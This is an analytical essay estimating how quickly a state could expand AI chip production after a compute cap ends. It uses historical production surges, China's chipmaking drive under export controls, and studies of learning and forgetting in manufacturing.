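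In May 1940, President Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 planes a year, and annual output passed that number in 1943. The number of planes built each year grew slightly more slowly on average than the packaging baseline, although output measured by weight grew faster as factories turned to heavy bombers. The industry was already expanding to fill British and French orders and could draw on car companies' factories and workers. Annual growth slowed from a factor of 3.2 in the first year to 1.1 in the last as the base became larger.

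Even there, new plants were slow to reach full output. Ford began building its bomber factory at Willow Run, near Detroit, in 1941. The factory completed its first aircraft in 1942 but did not approach its planned rate of one an hour until 1944. About three years from groundbreaking to full output is at the fast end of Wei's estimate for a fab. Aircraft assembly is more like packaging and server assembly than making processors, because managers could divide the work among many sites and add machines from many suppliers.

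Japan's conquests in South-East Asia cut the United States off from about 90 per cent of its natural rubber in early 1942. Washington paid for new synthetic rubber plants, and rubber, oil and chemical companies ran the plants and shared their patents. The first plant for the main wartime type of synthetic rubber opened that April. This case resembles fab construction more closely, since engineers had to build specialised plants and get a sensitive process working. Output grew tenfold in 1943, mainly because so little was made in 1942. The two years it took to reach large-scale production are therefore a better guide to chipmaking than the growth factor.

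American companies already understood much of the chemistry, and no single foreign supplier controlled an essential machine. A state would be in a similar position if it had a tested chip process and all the tools to run it, but not if it had neither.

**Vaccines.** Governments ordered Covid-19 vaccines before anyone knew they would work, so manufacturers could build production lines during the clinical trials. This is the clearest example of public money removing the fear of wasted investment. American officials also used the Defense Production Act to get scarce supplies for vaccine makers, which left less for others. In April 2021, the head of India's Serum Institute, the world's largest vaccine maker by volume, publicly asked President Biden to release raw materials it could not get from the United States.

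Like chips, vaccines need specialised inputs and strict quality tests. But a dose contains very little material, and manufacturers could adapt many existing drug plants around the world. Advanced processors have no comparable set of spare plants. The American vaccine rollout also started badly, with fewer than 3 million people receiving a dose by the end of 2020 instead of the 20 million officials had hoped for.

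After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Congress provided billions of dollars to expand American production of 155 mm artillery shells. The army eventually aimed to make 100,000 a month by late 2025, but in mid-2025 it was making about 40,000 and had moved the target to 2026. Output had not quite tripled in more than three years, even though shells are far simpler than chips and the army had been making 155 mm shells for decades.

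Part of the trouble was that the industry had shrunk after the Cold War. The United States had stopped making TNT, the usual explosive filling, in 1986 and relied on imports. It did not award a contract for a new plant until late 2024, and production there was due to begin in 2028. A chip industry that had closed its lines under a shutdown would probably have similar gaps. But the United States was not at war, and its government used much less compulsion than it had in 1942. Shell production therefore shows what generous funding can do in peacetime, while the Second World War cases are a better guide to a state that believes its survival is at stake.

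Well-known cases give too favourable a picture, because people remember the programmes that worked. In 1917, Congress voted $640 million for military aircraft, and officials promised more than 20,000. When the war ended in November 1918, only about 200 American-built combat planes were at the front. The United States did far better at building aircraft in the Second World War, when it felt the same sense of emergency but had a mature aircraft industry and more than two years between Roosevelt's call for planes and the heaviest fighting.

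A fairer sample would include every programme with a published target and compare each target with the result. Five cases are too few for an average, but they suggest that a forecaster shouldn't treat a government's target as the expected result, and that growth of about 2x a year from an established base is strong.

### Why a state might be slower

A company that builds a useless factory loses its own money, so it has a reason to check first that the factory is needed, whereas a government under pressure may fund everything. CNAS warns that governments supporting chip production without a common plan may all invest in the same well-known bottlenecks and neglect less visible inputs. Substrates, the layered boards that connect advanced packages to the rest of the server, were already scarce in 2026. TrendForce reports that the chairman of Unimicron, a Taiwanese manufacturer, said essential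 tools and materials for substrates came from small and medium-sized Japanese firms. His company had needed more than a dozen detailed meetings with customers and those suppliers over 18 months. A ministry that had just taken over the industry would start with much less information.

Priority orders can make matters worse if officials issue too many. In 1941 and 1942, American agencies gave so many contracts the highest ratings that factories could no longer use the ratings to decide what to make first. Synthetic rubber and aviation fuel plants, for instance, competed for the same valves and other equipment. In late 1942 the government announced a system that allocated steel, copper and aluminium directly, but it was not fully in force until the middle of 1943. An AI chip programme with fewer suppliers might need less time to set up such a system, but it would have fewer alternatives if officials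 made a mistake.

Politics also affects where factories go. TSMC prefers to introduce its newest processes in Taiwan, close to its research teams. It expects starting up its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. A government that feared losing access to Taiwan would probably insist on building at home anyway. That might make sense for security, but American fabs take longer to build than Taiwanese ones.

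Political pressure can sometimes help a state programme. In 1942, officials favoured making synthetic rubber from petroleum, but senators from farming states pressed for grain alcohol. The alcohol plants were ready before the petroleum plants and supplied most of the rubber's main ingredient in the programme's first full year.

Capacity that a government has paid to keep ready can still fail. In 2012, the United States chose Emergent BioSolutions' Baltimore plant for its pandemic reserve, and in 2020 it paid to hold space there. Workers then contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine, ruining up to 15 million doses, and regulators halted production. A state that maintained idle chip lines without testing them at full output would run a similar risk.

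Firms may also resist. American carmakers built more than three million cars in 1941 while the government was asking industry for weapons, and civilian production stopped only when Washington banned it in February 1942. When the US Commerce Department asked chip companies for data on the shortage in 2021, TSMC responded but withheld details about individual customers. In October 2026, Wei said that TSMC was discussing using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, and was open to different forms of partnership as long as TSMC ran the plant. A government could override that condition by law, but it would still need TSMC's engineers to get the production lines working.

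## Adjusting for the loss of foreign suppliers: China's chip drive

No country makes AI chips alone, and a government can give orders only to firms within its reach. The commercial expansion after 2023 used processors and packaging from Taiwan, memory from South Korea, tools and chemicals from Japan, lithography machines from the Netherlands, and designs, software and more tools from the United States. If trade ends when a compute cap collapses, a state has to replace what it used to import. China has been trying to do this since 2019, and its effort is the closest real example of a state-directed expansion of AI chip production.

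### What each country can make

"Yes" in the table means that factories in the country can do the step in volume, usually with some imported tools and materials.

| Country | Advanced processor wafers | HBM | Advanced packaging | EUV machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Yes | Some, in Micron's plants | Yes | No |
| South Korea | Yes, on a smaller scale | Yes | Yes, on a smaller scale | No |
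| Japan | Not yet in volume | Some, in a Micron plant | A little | No |
| Netherlands | No | No | No | Yes, with German mirrors and American light sources |
| United States | Some | Little or none | Some | No |
| China | Older processes only | Just starting | Yes, but behind TSMC | Prototype only |

The United States designs most of the world's AI chips and makes many of the tools used to manufacture them, but it would struggle to finish a chip without Asia. TSMC's Arizona fab has relied on Taiwan to package its AI processors. Intel has advanced packaging lines in New Mexico, but engineers would have to redesign and requalify a chip meant for CoWoS, TSMC's packaging process, before Intel could package it there. Micron, the only American maker of HBM, has produced it mainly in Japan and Taiwan, and the other two makers are South Korean. If the United States lost access to Asia, it would still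 have processor dies from Arizona but very little memory to package with them.

A state that loses its foreign suppliers keeps its installed tools, trained crews and stored parts, but it can't get new tools and materials, and it may lose maintenance for the tools it has. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, published in early 2025, describes how unevenly China has lost maintenance. In October 2022, Washington made American toolmakers withdraw their service engineers from China's advanced lines immediately, while Dutch and Japanese companies had to withdraw only their American staff. The Dutch and Japanese governments later restricted spare parts and upgrades but still allowed servicing of tools already in Chinese fabs.

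The toolmakers argued that if they left, Chinese engineers trained on the machines would quickly take over the work. In 2024, SemiAnalysis judged that losing American-linked equipment and support could cripple China's fabs within six months. If the toolmakers are right, a complete embargo would do less damage than that. Nobody has tested either claim, because foreign support never stopped completely.

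### Money and a captive market

Washington restricted sales to Huawei in May 2019. The following year it stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips and put SMIC on a trade blacklist. ASML never received permission to ship an EUV machine to China.

Beijing was already subsidising the industry. Its main national chip fund, the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. That is about $95 billion in total, slightly less than the $101 billion TSMC invested between 2023 and 2025. The comparison understates Chinese support because it leaves out local subsidies, cheap loans and tax breaks. However, the fund covers the whole chip industry, and only part of its money helps AI chips. That part includes the $2 billion that, according to Patel and colleagues, the fund invested from its third round in the memory maker CXMT.

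American export controls also gave Chinese chipmakers captive customers, which money alone could not easily have secured. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026) reports that SMIC used 68 per cent of its capacity in early 2023. By the third quarter of 2026 it was using 97.3 per cent, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. In a June 2026 survey, Chinese technology executives planned to spend 46 per cent of their AI chip budgets on local products over the next year, up from 30 per cent.

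Despite strong demand, SMIC invests far less than TSMC. *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand* (The Standard, 2026) reports that SMIC invested $3.4 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $3.3 billion a year earlier. TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in the full year. SMIC's figure excludes Huawei's own fabs, but it suggests that guaranteed buyers are not enough to raise investment to TSMC's level when a company can't get the best tools.

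### SMIC's wafers

SMIC is the only Chinese company that can mass-produce processors on a 7-nanometre process. Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that its capacity for 7-nanometre and more advanced chips would be 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. By these estimates, which they called conservative, capacity would grow by about 33% a year and double every 29 months.

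SMIC's reported plans are much more ambitious. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that the company wanted to raise its 7- and 5-nanometre capacity fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and to reach 500,000 by 2030. The two-year target requires capacity to grow 2.2 times a year, the same as the commercial baseline for packaging, but it implies that SMIC is starting from only 20,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues estimated 45,000, and from that level SMIC would need to grow only 1.5 times a year to reach 100,000 in two years.

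SMIC doesn't publish its 7-nanometre capacity, so outsiders can't settle which starting point is right, but its total capacity gives a rough check on the plan. In the second quarter of 2026, SMIC added capacity for 8,000 12-inch wafers a month across all its processes, according to The Standard. Even if all of that were for advanced chips, a year at the same pace would add 32,000 wafers a month. That is enough for the forecast by Patel and colleagues but not for the fivefold plan, which needs an extra 40,000 each year. Huawei's two new fabs might make up the difference, but in May they were not yet fully operational.

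In early 2025, Rhodium Group cited a *Financial Times* report that SMIC had raised the yield of its Ascend line from 20 to 40 per cent in a year. A later Bloomberg report, cited by Tom's Hardware, put the yield for the largest dies designed by Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip company, at about 20 per cent. Neither SMIC nor its customers publish yields, so there is no firm figure for late 2026.

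Huawei has responded by making its dies smaller. According to Epoch AI, the two processor dies in the 910C measure about 665 square millimetres each, and those in the new Ascend 950 about 400. If defects fall randomly across the wafer, then:

yield = *e*^(−defects per square centimetre × die area in square centimetres)

A 40 per cent yield on the 910C's larger die implies 0.138 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect rate, 58 per cent of the 950's smaller dies would work. More of them also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would produce about 2.6 times as many good dies. The 950 does only about two-thirds as many calculations a second as the 910C, but each wafer would still provide roughly 60 per cent more computing power. Huawei could get this one-time gain without any new tools.

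SMIC also produces chips slowly. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that turning a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip takes about eight months, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. A state using SMIC's methods would therefore wait about eight months after starting a new line for its first finished chips.

It isn't clear how far wafer supply limits Ascend production. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million 950-series chips. With die yields of 20 to 40 per cent and packaging yields of 75 per cent, SMIC would need roughly 4,000 to 8,000 wafers a month to make them, at most about a seventh of the 60,000 that Patel and colleagues think it can produce. Yet *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes this capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains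 China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) warned that competition for it could prevent Cambricon from tripling its output in 2026. Either SMIC has less capacity than Patel and colleagues think, or phone processors and other chips take most of it.

The shortage may get worse. Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, says SMIC's co-chief executive cited an industry view that a severe capacity shortage in 2027 would last until at least mid-2028.

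### How many Ascend chips?

In June 2025, the US Commerce Department estimated that China would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025) also cites a figure of 300,000 to 400,000 from sources familiar with Huawei's plans. Later estimates are much higher.

| Year | Lower figures | Higher figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | 507,000 (Patel and colleagues) |
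| 2025 | 200,000 (US government); 300,000–400,000 (sources close to Huawei) | 800,000 (Epoch AI); 805,000 (Patel and colleagues) |
| 2026 | About 300,000 (Patel and colleagues, forecast in 2025) | 1.5 million (Epoch AI) |

Huawei's stockpile of foreign parts is probably the largest source of the gap for 2025. Patel and colleagues count chips made with TSMC dies and say that output would have been much lower without those dies. An official estimating what China's own fabs could support might leave those chips out. The department also had an interest in a low number because it was defending its export controls.

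Some reports count dies and others count finished chips. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. At two dies per chip, that is 800,000 chips. The figure includes dies already in storage, so it doesn't measure new production alone. McGuire says SemiAnalysis forecast 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but Patel and colleagues, writing for the same firm, gave 805,000 for 2025 and about 300,000 for 2026.

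The 200,000 figure is probably far too low as a count of all Ascend chips, since Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues both estimate about four times as many. But it might be about right, or even too high, as an estimate of what China could have made that year without foreign dies or memory.

By the higher figures, Ascend output grew 1.6-fold in 2025 and will grow nearly 1.9-fold in 2026. The average is 1.7-fold a year, which doubles output every 15 months. Imported parts contributed to output in all three years, so this isn't the growth rate of a state working alone.

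### The limit set by memory

Huawei's new production depends heavily on CXMT, which is converting some of its ordinary memory lines to HBM. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis forecasts of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM.

| Year-end | HBM wafers started per month | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | – |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 6 times |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 1.8 times |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 1.8 times |

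The sixfold jump starts from a very small base, and CXMT has a lot of existing memory capacity it could divert. Patel and colleagues put its total capacity at more than 250,000 memory wafers a month in September 2025. The Western surge began similarly, when AI companies took wafers that would have gone into phones and computers. CXMT still has to install equipment for drilling and stacking the dies, and finished chips appear about five months after the wafers enter production.

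Even the figure for 2026 may be too high, because Chinese HBM was not yet in volume production when Downing wrote in November. There is certainly demand. *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for the year, including those with smuggled memory.

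If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, it could make about 240,000 chips in 2026, with the computing power of roughly 120,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI expects this output to reach just under a million H100 equivalents in 2028, which implies growth of about 2.9 times a year. Nvidia's output would grow from 23 million to nearly 100 million over the same period, or about 2.1 times a year.

Huawei would therefore be growing faster than Nvidia while producing about 1 per cent as much. If it could keep multiplying its output by 2.9 each year, it would need about five years to reach Nvidia's 2026 output. A forecaster who compared only the growth rates would conclude that losing foreign memory had not slowed China.

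Patel and colleagues also estimated that, with enough memory, Huawei could have made almost 1.2 million chips in 2025 instead of 805,000, and more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. If Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million for 2026 is right, scarce memory has cut output by at least 70 per cent. That is the most direct estimate of how much losing one foreign supplier reduced output, but it depends on how many working dies SMIC could supply, which outsiders can only estimate.

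### Fabs that failed

SMIC, Huawei and CXMT are the survivors of a wasteful programme. Wuhan Hongxin, founded in 2017, planned to spend 128 billion yuan (nearly $20 billion at the time) on a fab for 14- and 7-nanometre chips. Its founders had no record in chipmaking, but local officials backed the project, and in 2019 it recruited Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, as chief executive. It bought an advanced ASML lithography machine of the older, non-EUV type, then pledged it, unused, to a bank as security for a loan.

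In 2020 the district government disclosed that the project was short of money. Officials took it over and dismissed the staff in early 2021, before the fab had made any chips for sale. Quanxin, a similar project in the city of Jinan, also collapsed. Tsinghua Unigroup, one of the country's largest chip companies, entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2021, and in 2022 investigators detained several managers connected to the Big Fund.

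Wuhan Hongxin had government backing, a famous executive and at least one good machine, but it had never run a fab, whereas SMIC had been running them since the early 2000s. A forecaster who adds up announced fabs should discount those whose owners have never run one. If new entrants account for 40,000 of a planned 100,000 wafers a month and half of their capacity is never built, the total falls to 80,000. A government rushing to expand after a cap collapses may be especially willing to fund new entrants.

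### Building an EUV machine

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. NDTV Profit's *How The Extra Ultravoilet Lithographic Machine Became China's Project Manhattan?* summarises the investigation. Former ASML engineers helped build the prototype, which the team finished in early 2025. Huawei coordinates the suppliers and research institutes involved. The machine can generate EUV light but has not made working chips, partly because its optics are not precise enough. Officials hope to make chips with the technology between 2028 and 2030.

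ASML delivered its first demonstration EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers began using EUV in volume production around 2019. If China also takes 13 years, counting from 2025, it would reach volume production around 2038. It may need less time because it is copying a design known to work and has people who helped develop the original. But it also has to replace ASML's suppliers, above all the German company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors.

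In October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt prototype EUV light source, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. But ASML needed about 250 watts for volume production. The start-up claims that 90 per cent of its components are Chinese and promises a commercial product in three to five years.

Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that South Korean specialists doubt China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years and see other reasons for it to publicise prototypes. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thinks China may want to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points out that state-funded projects have to show results and attract more money. South Korea's chipmakers compete with China's, which could bias these specialists,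 but the gap between 15 and 250 watts supports their doubts.

Progress on older lithography machines could matter sooner. SMIC makes its 7-nanometre chips without EUV by using deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines to print the finest layers in several passes. This work requires immersion DUV machines, which China began producing itself in July 2026, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). Li describes a move towards limited commercial use, and Ahn said in October that he had not yet heard of a Chinese machine of this general type in mass production.

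The manufacturer Shanghai Micro Electronics claims, according to Global Times, that its machines have processed more than 10 million wafers in Chinese factories. Those are dry lithography machines, which can't print patterns as fine as immersion machines can. If reliable immersion machines follow, a state under a complete embargo could add 7-nanometre capacity, though its processors would still fall behind those made with EUV.

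### Fast growth at a low level

China's record supports two different conclusions about a state that loses its suppliers. One is that such a state can keep expanding without the best tools. SMIC reached 7 nanometres without EUV, Huawei designed chips around its shortage of memory, and Ascend output has roughly tripled in two years. In 2025 CSIS concluded that export controls could slow and disrupt China's efforts but not stop them.

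McGuire, who supports tight controls, argues that denial is working. His high scenario assumed 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and 2 million in 2026, which would still give Huawei only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in the first year and 4 per cent in the second. He called these assumptions very aggressive. The 2025 assumption has since matched the best estimates, but Huawei's share has remained small. Epoch AI puts it below 4 per cent in 2026, and the top of its range is no higher than 6 per cent.

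The evidence fits both views, because CSIS describes growth and McGuire describes a level. The table compares China's yearly growth with that of the commercial expansion, using the closest available measures.

| Measure | China | Commercial expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | 1.7 times (Ascend, 2024–26) | 1.9 times (Trainium2, 2025); 1.3 times (Nvidia, 2025–26) |
| Computing power of chips | About 1.5 times (Ascend, 2025–26) | 2.5 times (since 2024) |
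| Advanced processor wafers | 1.3 times (SMIC capacity, forecast for 2025–27) | 1.5 times (world output, 2024–25) |
| HBM | 6 times, then 1.8 times (CXMT wafers, forecast) | 1.9 times (revenue, 2024–25) |
| Advanced packaging | No published series | 2.2 times (CoWoS capacity, 2023–25) |

Computing power gives the fairest comparison because both figures count chips in H100 equivalents, although the Chinese figure covers only one company for one year. Counts of finished chips are misleading because Nvidia has been putting more silicon into each one. The wafer figures compare capacity in China with output elsewhere, and the HBM figures compare wafers with dollars. Packaging, the measure behind the main commercial baseline, can't be compared directly.

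China's computing power has grown by about 1.5 times a year, compared with a commercial rate of 2.5. Part of that growth came from stored and smuggled parts, which a state under a stricter embargo might not have. But in 2026 Huawei moved to a chip with smaller dies and less computing power, probably to improve yields. It plans to double performance with each new generation, so computing power could grow faster than chip numbers in later years.

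How much the low level matters depends on what the state wants. In a race with a coalition that has TSMC, ASML and the Korean memory makers, 4 per cent is a severe handicap. But if the aim is to exceed a treaty limit, the relevant comparison is with that limit, not with Nvidia's output. Under the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, a thousand H100s could complete a forbidden training run in about a month. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 has the computing power of 880,000 H100s.

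### Export controls and a collapsed cap

Export controls and a hostile end to a compute cap would each cut a state off from its foreign suppliers and give its own chipmakers guaranteed customers, but they could differ greatly in other ways.

| | China under export controls | A state cut off after a cap collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign tools | Many still on sale | Possibly none |
| Servicing | Continued in part | Could stop overnight |
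| Chipmakers at the start | Running and growing | Running, idle or closed, depending on the cap |
| Foreign computing power | Rented chips, some legal imports and smuggling | Probably much less |
| World technology | Advancing quickly | May have stood still during the cap |
| Rivals' aim | To stay ahead while still trading | Possibly to stop the programme altogether |

China has kept considerable access to foreign chipmaking tools despite export controls. Patel and colleagues note that it could still import an ASML machine capable of making 7-nanometre chips, and that Japan and the Netherlands often followed new American rules only months later, if at all. The controls do not cover most of the machines for bonding one die on top of another, which Huawei needs for its long-term plans. Besi, a Dutch company that leads the market for one type, made 45 per cent of its sales in China in the last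 quarter of 2025, up from about 27 per cent in the first half of the year, according to Epoch AI.

China's chip designers and AI companies also kept working with foreign technology. McGuire notes that Chinese firms can legally rent American AI chips through cloud services abroad, which reduces the damage from weak production at home. A state would probably lose that option quickly if its rivals believed it was racing towards dangerous AI.

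The cap could also leave a state in a better position than China's. If the agreement had frozen chip technology for ten years, the state's rivals would not have moved on to better processes, and its old machines would be less outdated. A state that foresaw the agreement's collapse could also have stockpiled exactly the tools and materials it expected to lose, whereas China had to guess which items Washington would restrict next, though leaks often helped.

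The end of a cap need not end trade. If the United States left together with Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, the group would still have every supplier behind the commercial surge, so a forecaster should make no deduction for lost suppliers. For a state that could still buy older tools and some foreign parts, China's growth of about 1.5 times a year is a reasonable starting point. Under a complete embargo, that figure is better treated as a ceiling unless the state has stored several years of supplies or can already make its own tools.

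## Adjusting for lost know-how

China's chipmakers kept producing throughout their drive for self-sufficiency, so their record can't show what happens to skill when production stops. A compute cap could hold AI chip production down for years. A state that then reopened its lines might have the tools, money and suppliers but too few people who knew how to make working chips.

### What the recipes leave out

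A fab's written instructions, called recipes, set the temperature, gas flow and duration of each step, but they don't cover everything an engineer needs to know. Two machines of the same model can behave slightly differently, and an experienced engineer may recognise from the pattern of bad dies on a wafer which machine has drifted. People learn this by working with the machines and with each other. Skill that is learned this way and not fully recorded in documents is called tacit knowledge.

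Intel's engineers can't always tell which details of a fab affect its yield, so under a policy called "Copy Exactly" they reproduce a development fab's equipment, suppliers and even plumbing in each new factory. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) lists know-how among the industry's main inputs and points out that the companies that develop tools, materials and design software need years of it too.

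### How yield rises with practice

Economists describe improvement through practice with a learning curve, in which the cost of a unit falls by a fixed share each time total past output doubles:

cost of the *n*th unit = cost of the first unit × *n*^(−*b*), where *b* = −log₂(1 − *r*)

*r* is the share of unit cost saved with each doubling of cumulative output. If *r* is 20 per cent, *b* is about 0.32. At that rate, if the first unit costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the 1,024th about 11. The same formula can describe defects instead of cost.

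Chipmakers' costs fall with experience mostly because yields improve. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that as many as 90 per cent of chips can be faulty early in a product's life and fewer than 10 per cent later. They studied 32 firms' quarterly shipments of seven generations of DRAM memory chips between 1974 and 1992. Costs fell by an average of 20 per cent with each doubling of output, with estimates for individual products ranging from 10 to 27 per cent.

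Irwin and Klenow had no data on costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares, using a standard model of how firms compete. Time could also explain what looks like learning, since technology improves while output accumulates. They cite an earlier study that found no significant learning in DRAM after controlling for time and current output. Their own simpler estimates, however, held up when they included time.

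They also found that a firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a competitor making one. But competitors together made so many more chips that the firm still learned more from them in total, and it learned as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones. A state that withdraws from a compute cap on bad terms with other countries could lose much of this benefit. After a worldwide shutdown, there would be no competitors to learn from.

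Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, conclude that yields rise through deliberate efforts to find and fix problems, not automatically as a fab runs more wafers. They also found that some knowledge is specific to the place where engineers develop a process and is effectively lost when the process moves. A state that restarted ten lines with enough good engineers for three might therefore see little yield improvement on the other seven.

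### Measuring what organisations forget

The basic learning curve counts all past output equally, however old it is. To allow for forgetting, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, let a fixed share of experience disappear each month:

experience this month = *k* × experience last month + last month's output

The monthly retention rate, *k*, is 1 if nothing is forgotten. A study of American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War, related each yard's monthly output to its labour, number of building berths and accumulated experience. The study's best-known estimate of *k* is 0.75, so a yard would lose a quarter of its experience every month unless new work replaced it.

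Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to primary records in the National Archives to allow for differences in what the yards were building. He found much less forgetting and concluded that the true rate might well be zero. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an online essay, quotes a 2025 book by the physicist César Hidalgo that puts Thompson's estimates at 3 to 6 per cent a month, compared with 15 to 25 per cent for Argote and her colleagues. Even at 3 to 6 per cent a month, an idle yard would lose between 31 and 52 per cent of its experience in a year.

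Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses Lockheed's record of the labour hours spent on each of the 250 L-1011 airliners it built between 1970 and 1984. The hours per plane fell as a learning curve would predict until the 112th plane, then rose again. That plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Lockheed's output had varied from 4 to 42 planes a year, with layoffs in the slow periods, and in 1978 it introduced a version with a shorter fuselage.

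A standard learning curve fitted the first 112 planes well but the full series badly. Allowing for forgetting cut the unexplained variation (the sum of squared errors) by more than three-quarters. When Benkard also allowed for incomplete transfer of skill to the new version, he estimated monthly retention of experience at 0.96. The table shows how much experience an idle producer would keep at these rates.

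| Monthly retention | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (Argote and colleagues) | 3% | 0.003% | Practically nothing |
| 0.96 (Benkard) | 61% | 23% | 0.7% |
| 1.00 (Thompson's lower limit for forgetting) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Losing experience cuts output by a smaller percentage than the experience lost. If costs fall by 20 per cent with each doubling of experience, unit costs rise by about 17 per cent on a line that keeps 61 per cent of its experience and by about 60 per cent on one that keeps 23 per cent. Benkard's own learning rates are higher, at 35 to 40 per cent, and costs would then rise by 36 to 43 per cent after one idle year. The damage is also limited, since a crew that has forgotten everything should do no worse than beginners.

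When skill vanishes quickly, a new crew can also replace it quickly. At a monthly retention rate of 0.75, a line that runs steadily never holds more experience than about four months of production would give it, because older experience disappears as fast as new work adds to it. At 0.96, it holds the equivalent of 25 months. If both lines closed for ten years and reopened at their old rates of production, the line with 0.75 retention would regain 90 per cent of its former experience in eight months, while the one with 0.96 would need 56 months. The Liberty ship estimate, which implies rapid forgetting, is therefore not the worst case for a long cap.

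### Why the estimates disagree

Forgetting is easy to confuse with other causes of low productivity. Some shipyards moved from standard Liberty ships to tankers and army transports, which took more work. In an analysis that treated all the ships as alike, that extra work could look like lost skill. Thompson's records let him separate the two.

The L-1011 result has drawn a similar objection. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a study by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, the last two of whom had been economists at Lockheed's competitor McDonnell Douglas. Using that company's records for its MD-80 airliner, they found that strikes, parts shortages and airlines' demands for spares explained the rise in costs well without organisational forgetting. When they applied the same approach to the L-1011, the role of forgetting became much smaller, but they had no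 Lockheed data on parts shortages and had to use a substitute measure.

Costs rose slightly around strikes at the two companies, then soon returned to normal. Managers and supervisors had stayed and worked on the production line, which preserved the organisation's knowledge. This suggests that know-how can survive an interruption of a few months, but it is much weaker evidence about a shutdown in which the managers leave too.

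Working conditions also affect retention. Under Lockheed's union contract, senior workers could claim better jobs when the company was hiring and displace junior colleagues when it was cutting back. In the aircraft industry, one vacancy could set off as many as ten job changes, each requiring retraining. Retention also depends on the type of work, and much of the work in a fab is procedural. According to *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a laboratory study, psychologists have found that people forget a good deal about procedural tasks, such as operating a computer, but little about continuous-control tasks, such as riding a bicycle.

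None of these producers closed for ten years and then reopened. The ten-year figures in the table assume that the same share of experience disappears every month, but losses could slow after an initial period of rapid forgetting or speed up when a generation of engineers retires. A retention rate between 0.96 and 1 seems reasonable for a one-year halt. For a ten-year halt, cases in which people tried to recover an old skill are more informative than the formula.

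### Nuclear weapons and Fogbank

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) asked whether the ability to build nuclear weapons could disappear. The US weapons designers they interviewed stressed the judgement that newcomers acquire from senior colleagues and from tests. Designers needed this judgement to know when to trust computer models, which left out some of the physics. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design work stopped for long enough, everyone with this judgement would die or forget it, and a later government would have to reinvent the weapons.

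They cited other countries' nuclear weapons programmes as evidence for this. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years to test a copy after Moscow began its all-out effort in August 1945. The Manhattan Project, which had no design to copy, took about three years. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and still needed more than five years.

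Much of that time was spent producing plutonium, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate design skill. Evidence on the other side comes from the 1960s, when the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published information. They produced a credible design in less than three years, but they did not have to build it. A state restarting chip production would share those physicists' advantage of knowing that the product could work, but it would also have to manufacture the product at high yield.

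The United States lost the skill to make Fogbank, a classified material used in some of its nuclear warheads, after the Y-12 plant in Tennessee stopped producing it in 1989. The government needed more when it decided in 2000 to refurbish one type of warhead. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that few records of the process survived and that almost all the experienced staff had retired or left.

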